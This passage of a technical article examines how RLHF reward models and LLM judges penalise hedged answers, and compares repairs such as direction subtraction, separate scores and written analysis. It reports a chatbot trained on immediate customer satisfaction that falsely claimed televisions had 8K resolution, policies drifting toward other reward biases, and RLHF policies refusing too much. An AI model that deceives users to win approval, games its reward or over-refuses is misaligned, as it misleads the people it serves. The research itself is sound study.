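These are correlations, and the HH-RLHF feature combines real hedges with evasions. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results don't show what people think of a hedge before a factual answer like "Nouakchott". Still, a 14-point drop indicates a moderate dislike at most, and a reward model that gave every hedged response a 95% chance of losing would exaggerate it.

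### What users do with a hedge

Zhou and colleagues also studied how users respond to hedges. They asked 25 people about obscure capital cities and showed them the beginning of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin. The participants never saw which city Marvin named, so they had to decide from the wording alone whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

| Wording | People who relied on it | Average score from the reward model |
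|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 86.3% | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Hedge | 9.5% | −1.86 |

People relied on plain statements almost as much as on expressions of certainty. Readers therefore take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so a policy that stops hedging sounds sure of everything. But the reward model scored expressions of certainty much lower than plain statements. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone may believe "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" and still find it annoying.

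The exact phrase strongly affected whether people relied on it. 4% relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 44% for "I think it's", 64% for "I believe it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". Each figure is based on 25 people, so one person changes it by 4 points, but readers evidently interpret "I think" quite differently from one another.

In a second experiment, new participants played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's complete answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would finish with zero points.

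When Marvin hedged all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Two other groups met five misleading answers during the first 20 rounds:

| Misleading answers | Right decisions in the early rounds | Right decisions in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
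| Five wrong answers stated with certainty | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with a hedge | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges hurt players' decisions more at first, but the effect wore off once Marvin's wording became reliable. Confident mistakes had a longer effect. Players who had met them were still deciding badly in the later rounds, when every answer had the appropriate wording. The game is easier than real life because chatbot users seldom find out straight away whether an answer was right. The team also excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to filter out people who weren't trying.

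### What people choose and what serves them

The game shows why a comparison can miss the value of a hedge. A player who makes 97% of decisions correctly finishes with 23 or 24 points out of 25. If Marvin gave the same answers without hedges, the player could rely only on luck and general knowledge and would finish near zero, so the hedges account for almost the whole score. Yet in a comparison of two correct answers, the one without a hedge would probably still win, because a single pair can't show how well the hedges mark mistakes over many questions.

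Even a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly can train a policy that serves them badly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *RLHS* with a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one or none. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on its price relative to the cheapest suitable one.

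When the reward came from customers' preferences right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but the value of their purchases fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two of them did.

Liang and colleagues then let the customers see how the purchase had turned out before judging the conversation. The chatbot trained on these judgments admitted that no television had 8K resolution, and both satisfaction and the value of the purchases rose. A language model played the customers in these training runs, so the results are limited evidence about people. However, the team reports that real participants in a separate study also made better purchases with the chatbot trained this way and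 were more satisfied with it.

A developer who overrules users' choices for their own good may just be imposing a personal taste for caution. Liang and colleagues' approach largely avoids this problem because the customer still makes the later judgment, with more knowledge than before.

Expressing doubt also doesn't always help. In the user study for *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw how uncertain a language model was about its whole answer became less confident in their own final answers. But the displays did not measurably widen the gap in confidence between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. Doubt that doesn't match the model's mistakes makes people less sure without helping them decide what to check. In Zhou and colleagues' game, the hedges helped because they marked all the wrong answers and no others.

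A developer can test whether people choose the responses that benefit them by having them judge each pair twice, once as usual and once after learning the correct answer. The pairs should contain right and wrong answers in the same proportion as the policy's own hedged answers, because in hindsight a hedge will look needless if the answer was right and wise if it was wrong. Suppose the policy is right in 60% of the cases where it hedges, and hedged responses win 40% of the votes before people learn the answers and 65% afterwards. A reward model that predicts 40% then matches people's first choices, but training a policy on its scores would remove warnings that the same people would have preferred to get once they knew the answers.

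## Repairing the score or replacing it

If a reward model penalizes hedges more than people do, a developer can sometimes repair it without further training. Fein and colleagues do this by editing the hidden state just before the last layer turns it into a score.

### Subtracting the hedge

The repair starts with pairs of responses that differ only in a hedge. The team took at least 500 questions from each of the four datasets in their hedge test and used the same plain and hedged wordings. They averaged the last-token hidden states of the hedged answers and subtracted the average for the plain ones. The result is a list of numbers that points from plain answers toward hedged ones. Scaling it to length 1 gives the hedge direction, p:

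p = (mean h_hedged − mean h_plain) / ‖mean h_hedged − mean h_plain‖

To score a new response, the program removes the part of its hidden state that lies along p:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far the hidden state extends in the hedge direction, and α sets how much of that component the program removes. At α = 1, the program removes all of that component.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for the content of the answer and one for hedging. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" has the state (2, 1), the hedge direction is (0, 1), and the final weights are (1, −0.8). The score is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Here p · h = 1, so the repair changes the state to (2, 0), and the score rises to 2.0. If the wrong answer, "It's Nouadhibou", has the state (1.5, 0), it scores 1.5 with or without the repair, so it outscores the hedged correct answer only before the repair.

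When the last layer is linear, the developer can get the same scores by changing the weights instead:

w_new = w − α (w · p) p

In the example, the weights become (1, 0). The developer can save them and use the reward model as before, so scoring takes no extra compute after the repair.

At α = 1, the new weights have no component along the hedge direction. Hedged and plain answers in the examples that defined p then get the same average score. A hedge in a single answer still raises or lowers its score, because hidden states also differ in other directions. The repair is useful only if those remaining differences depend on whether the answer is right.

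They did in Fein and colleagues' tests. The table shows Skywork-Llama-8B before and after the repair. The last two rows again split the questions by whether the original model ranked the plain answers correctly.

| How often | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | BigBench | PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedged correct scores above plain wrong | 26.5% → 68.1% | 46.3% → 73.0% | 43.0% → 66.5% | 66.8% → 81.1% |
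| hedged wrong scores above plain wrong | 0.7% → 60.2% | 2.4% → 47.1% | 10.0% → 55.7% | 8.3% → 76.0% |
| plain correct scores above hedged correct (ranking right) | 100.0% → 59.9% | 99.7% → 65.4% | 93.1% → 58.6% | 98.8% → 74.3% |
| plain correct scores above hedged correct (ranking wrong) | 100.0% → 50.8% | 98.6% → 33.7% | 91.4% → 47.3% | 87.2% → 23.1% |

After the repair, the hedge lowered the score on MMLU in 65.4% of cases where the model had ranked the answers correctly and in only 33.7% of cases where it had not. The hidden states evidently contained some information about the model's reliability, which the large fixed penalty had obscured.

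The repair also makes the reward model worse at rejecting needless hedges. On GSM8K-MC, in the group the model had ranked correctly, a hedged correct answer now outscores the plain one about 40% of the time. Best-of-n selection would then return the needlessly hedged answer.

Ranking accuracy elsewhere hardly suffered. Fein and colleagues report an average of 70.1% on RewardBench 2 both before and after the repair. (Their figures for the five separate models average 69.8% afterwards, mostly because the weak DeBERTa model fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. None of the others changed by more than 0.6 points.)

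The size of the scores changed much more. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 to 5.2. If a developer then trained a policy with the same β as before, the penalty for moving away from the starting model would be about four times as strong relative to the reward. The developer might wrongly conclude that the policy learns less from the repaired reward model. The smaller gap also suggests that the direction captures more than one phrase, perhaps directness in general.

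Some evidence suggests that the repair works on hedges it was not built from. Fein and colleagues collected 257 pairs of responses from RewardBench 2 whose order the repair had reversed, and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each response expressed. The responses that scored higher after the repair averaged 3.29 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for those that scored higher before.

### Where subtraction fails

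The same method works fairly well for length. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored padded correct solutions above wrong ones 56.2% of the time, and 75.5% of the time after the direction from concise to padded solutions was removed. Its accuracy on concise solutions stayed at about 82%.

Correcting for stated confidence takes more care. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" confidence at several strengths, then retested whether the confidence level a reward model favors correlates with a correct ranking. The table gives the correlations.

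| Reward model | No repair | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by more than half for the other two. Those two models' preference for stated confidence was partly a preference for justified confidence, and subtraction removes both. A developer therefore has to choose α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

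The repair does not work for agreement with the user. The test adds a suggestion to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is Nouadhibou". On questions that the reward models got right without a suggestion, they scored the user's wrong suggestion highest between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues removed the direction from disagreement to agreement. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, the rate of favoring a wrong suggestion fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model got wrong by itself, the rate of favoring a correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on the math questions, the rate of favoring wrong suggestions rose.

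A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, and often good evidence when the reward model can't identify the correct answer on its own. No single direction separates deference to the user from sensible use of that evidence, so subtracting a direction to remove the deference also removes the sensible use.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how a repaired reward model can pass every test and still train a worse policy. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and each partly indicates quality. If a developer stops the policy from gaining reward through one of them, training pushes it toward the others.

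Hedging shows the mechanism clearly. Suppose a developer worries about long answers and subtracts a penalty for every token:

r = r_model − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

With λ at 8, a nine-token hedge now lowers the score by 0.72, on top of whatever the reward model already takes off. The developer intended to discourage padding, but a policy can also shorten its answers by leaving out expressions of uncertainty.

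Lamparth and colleagues tested such a penalty by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They trained the model four times at each of three values of λ. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the strongest penalty. AUC again measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

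| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. The policy also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both problems.

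It is less clear that the damage came from pressure moving from length to confidence. Confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. Perhaps the shorter answers left out reasoning that had helped the policy answer correctly, and its stated confidence did not fall with its accuracy. Either way, a developer who had checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the repair a success. The experiment covers only one policy and one reward model.

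The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The outcome depends on the policy as well as the reward model. For example, one starting policy might hedge as often in its short answers as in its long ones, while another might give only confident short answers. The same length penalty would make the second policy more confident but not the first. The reward model's test results would be identical, because neither policy wrote the test responses.

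Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the answers a policy produces under the old score and under the new one, using either best-of-n or a short training run, and repeating this with at least two starting models. The developer should measure correctness, length, confidence and flattery each time, including those the repair did not target. Of the 30 published repairs they surveyed, none came with all of this evidence.

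Their retest of a method by Huang and colleagues shows why this matters. The method fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Over pooled responses to many prompts, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within single prompts from a set of general chat questions, all four of the newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one.

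Fein and colleagues' length repair did better in the same kind of test, improving the selected chat responses for four of five reward models. They did not train a policy on scores with the hedge direction removed. Such a policy might hedge only where it is unsure, or it might hedge everywhere because expressing doubt no longer lowers its score.

### Is the single number at fault?

One number per answer is enough to rank plain and hedged answers in the ideal order, for example with scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and 0. A reward model that penalizes every hedge has learned the wrong scores, and a new model with a different output format won't fix this if it learns from the same comparisons.

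A single number doesn't show why an answer scored low, and training fixes how much each quality counts relative to the others. An ordinary reward model also has to produce the number in one pass, without first working through the question. Each of these limits has led researchers to a different replacement.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

A reward model can have several outputs, one for each quality, and combine them in a weighted sum:

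r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Scoring still takes one pass, and the developer can see which quality lowered the total. The extra work comes before training, when someone has to rate every training response on every quality. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model with 70 billion parameters to rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding discrimination. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict those ratings, so it also learned the larger model's mistakes.

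The hard part is choosing the weights. In the earlier invented example with difficult questions, correctness added 0.20 to the score and a hedge subtracted 0.41, so a hedged correct answer scored below a plain wrong one. With separate scores, the developer can triple the weight of correctness, which puts the hedged correct answer 0.19 ahead. But this also triples the effect of every error in the correctness score. There may be many such errors, because Huo and colleagues found correctness the hardest quality to read from a reward model's hidden states.

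Li and colleagues give a rule less weight the more widely its ratings are spread. They measure the spread with entropy, H, which is zero when all responses get the same rating and highest when every rating is equally common. Each rule's weight is proportional to exp(−H/2). On one dataset, the correlation between a rule's entropy and its accuracy at predicting people's choices was −0.96. They report that the method beats equal weights and an ordinary single-score model on the safety part of RewardBench.

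The correlation is based on ten rules, and the method could go badly wrong with other qualities. A rating that is the same for every response has zero entropy and gets the largest possible weight, though it can't distinguish any two responses. Suppose half the responses are correct and 99% are polite, with each quality rated yes or no. Correctness has an entropy of 0.69 and politeness 0.06, so politeness would get 58% of the weight. Separate scores make sense when a developer has a reason to value one quality over another and can check each score against people's judgments.

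### Reward models that write before they judge

Some reward models write out their reasoning before they reach a verdict. This lets them work through a math problem or list the claims in an answer, which they may not be able to do in a single pass. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that compares two responses and can either name the better one in its first token or write an analysis first.

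The table compares the accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter model with that of Skywork-Qwen-8B, an ordinary reward model built on the same base model. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and resist being swayed by style, and JudgeBench contains difficult questions where one answer is objectively better than the other.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
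| Skywork-Qwen-8B, one score per response | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Verdict in the first token | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Analysis, then verdict | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Analysis only when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 |

Writing an analysis raised the model's accuracy on all three tests, by 4 to 8 points. Skywork-Qwen-8B is nearly as accurate overall without writing an analysis, and does slightly better on two of the tests. But Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 comparisons, while Skywork's developers used about 20 million. On these tests, written analysis seems to substitute for a great deal of training data, and its advantage is clearest on RM-Bench.

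Writing an analysis takes hundreds of tokens per judgment. In the last row, the program checks the probabilities for the first token and requests an analysis only if the two verdicts have similar probabilities and the model also gives noticeable probability to tokens that aren't verdicts. This reduced token use by 22.5% on average, with almost no change in accuracy. The reduction was 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, so it is smallest where the questions are hard.

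A model that compares pairs is also awkward to use with many candidates. An ordinary reward model finds the best of 64 responses in 64 short passes. A pairwise model needs 63 comparisons if each winner is compared with the next response, and 2,016 if every response is compared with every other. For these reasons, written judgments are better suited to evaluation, data filtering and difficult cases than to a long training run in which every response needs a reward.

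None of the three tests measures the effect of hedges separately. RM-Bench comes closest because it measures whether style can outweigh content, but a reward model can write a careful analysis and still lower an answer's score for saying "I'm not sure."

*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has the reward model write a better response instead of a judgment. In training, the reward model learns to turn the rejected response into the chosen one, and to copy the chosen response when given it. A program then compares the policy's response with the reward model's version. Each token gets +1 until the first difference. After that, a token gets 0 if it matches the token the reward model would choose next and −1 if it doesn't.

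The policy therefore learns which words to change without extra human labels. In a dialogue summarization task with a 2-billion-parameter policy, ordinary RLHF lengthened the average summary from 147 to 162, while the new method kept it at 149. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the starting model's, and it preferred the new method's over the starting model's more often than it preferred ordinary RLHF's. In a safety task, policies trained with ordinary RLHF learned to refuse too much and lost most of their usefulness. The new method largely prevented this.

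The team tested only small policies, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and used mainly language models as judges. The method also assumes that the chosen response is a correction of the rejected one. If annotators chose "It's Nouakchott" over "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", the model learns to delete the hedge, and every word of the hedge can then lose reward.

### LLM judges

A developer can use an LLM judge instead of a reward model. The judge needs no training on comparisons and can apply a new standard as soon as the developer rewrites its instructions. It takes about as much compute per verdict as a reward model that generates text, or more if the judge is larger.

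*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) introduces EMBER, a test of whether LLM judges treat hedges fairly. GPT-4o added hedges or strengtheners to answers that people had already marked as right or wrong, without changing the content. In one part of the test, the judge saw a single answer next to a reference answer and had to decide whether it was correct. In the other, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair.

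The table shows how often each judge accepted a correct GPT-4 answer (first part) and how often it chose a correct response over a plain wrong one (second part). It compares plain and hedged versions of the correct answer.

| Judge | Accepts a correct answer | Chooses the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
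| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

In the second part, a judge without the correct answer may reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of error. That reasoning doesn't apply to the first part, where the judge was given the reference answer. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct answers still fell by 19 percentage points when they contained hedges. People given the same task were right 87.3% of the time with plain answers and 87.0% with hedged ones, although only three people judged each version.

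Lee and colleagues also measured how hedging affects a comparison of two chatbots. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger model, GPT-4o, won 58.6% of comparisons against GPT-3.5-turbo. After the team added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%, so a developer who relied on that judge would have picked the weaker chatbot because it sounded more certain.

These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The larger Llama model was much steadier than the smaller one, which gives some reason to expect improvement, but GPT-4o's result with reference answers shows that a capable judge can still have the fault. A developer can easily repeat the test by adding hedges to a few hundred answers of known quality and counting how many verdicts change. Lee and colleagues found that better instructions helped some judges without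 solving the problem, so the developer should run the test with the exact instructions the judge will use.

### Checking the answer itself

For some prompts, a rule-based check like those in *Nemotron-Cascade* can replace the reward model. Such a check takes little compute and isn't affected by tone, so "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" counts as correct, just like "It's Nouakchott".

Simple checks can also be wrong. A program that only searches for the word "Nouakchott" would accept "It's Nouadhibou, not Nouakchott", and a policy in training might learn to pass by listing several cities. Asking for the final answer in a fixed format prevents most of these errors. Most requests to a chatbot, however, have no known answer to compare with, which is harder to fix.

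Where answers are known, a developer can reward hedges directly. Suppose, as before, that a needless hedge causes 1 unit of trouble and a hedge on a wrong answer spares the reader 5. The following rewards fit those costs:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| correct, plain | 0 |
| correct, hedged | −1 |
| wrong, hedged | −5 |
| wrong, plain | −10 |

These rewards follow the ideal order. If the policy's answer has probability q of being right, a plain answer earns −10(1 − q) on average and a hedged one earns −q − 5(1 − q). The hedged answer earns more when q is below about 83%, the same threshold as before. The policy therefore gets the most reward on average by hedging exactly when a hedge helps the reader. A reward model that sees one response at a time can't provide this incentive unless it can tell whether the answer is right.

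The program still has to detect hedges, and a policy may learn wording that the program misses. A policy that learns to hedge well on trivia also may not hedge well when someone asks about a persistent cough. A sensible compromise is to use the program where the answer is known and a repaired reward model elsewhere, then test the policy's hedges on both kinds of question.

### Matching the repair to the fault

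The tests in earlier sections point to different faults, and a repair for one may do nothing for another. For example, if annotators preferred confident mistakes, a reward model that predicts their choices well has no internal error to fix. The table includes the confidence methods PPO-M and PPO-C, training on paraphrases, and training on counterexamples, all described in earlier sections.

| Fault | Repair | Evidence | Risk |
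|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge lowers the score of right and wrong answers alike | Remove the hedge direction | Skywork-Llama-8B scored hedged correct answers above plain wrong ones in 68.1% of GSM8K-MC cases, up from 26.5% | Needless hedges score higher, and score gaps can shrink |
| High stated confidence raises the score of any response | PPO-M or PPO-C | Lower calibration error than ordinary PPO in 23 and 24 of 24 tests | Confidence may fall for right and wrong answers alike |
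| Padding lowers the score of a correct answer | Remove the length direction | AllenAI-Llama-8B scored padded correct solutions above wrong ones 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2% | Training may push the policy toward another bias |
| The score changes when only the wording does | Train on paraphrases | Higher accuracy on altered text in three of four parts of RewardBench | Lower accuracy on the original text |
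| The model favors a feature that people don't | Train on counterexamples | Disagreement with people over jargon fell by 17 points | The model may end up favoring the feature less than people do |
| Agreeing with the user raises the score of wrong answers | Check against known answers, since direction removal fails | Removal also made the model side less with users who were right | Most prompts have no known answer |
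| One number hides a poor balance between qualities | Separate scores with chosen weights | Li and colleagues report better results on RewardBench's safety tasks | A useless rating can get a large weight |
| The model misses errors that it could find by reasoning | Written analysis before the verdict | Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 80.3 to 88.2 | High cost, and the judge may itself penalize hedges |
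| Annotators rewarded confident mistakes | Collect new comparisons with sources and enough time | Indirect: hurried crowdworkers missed most errors in confident text | Slow and expensive |
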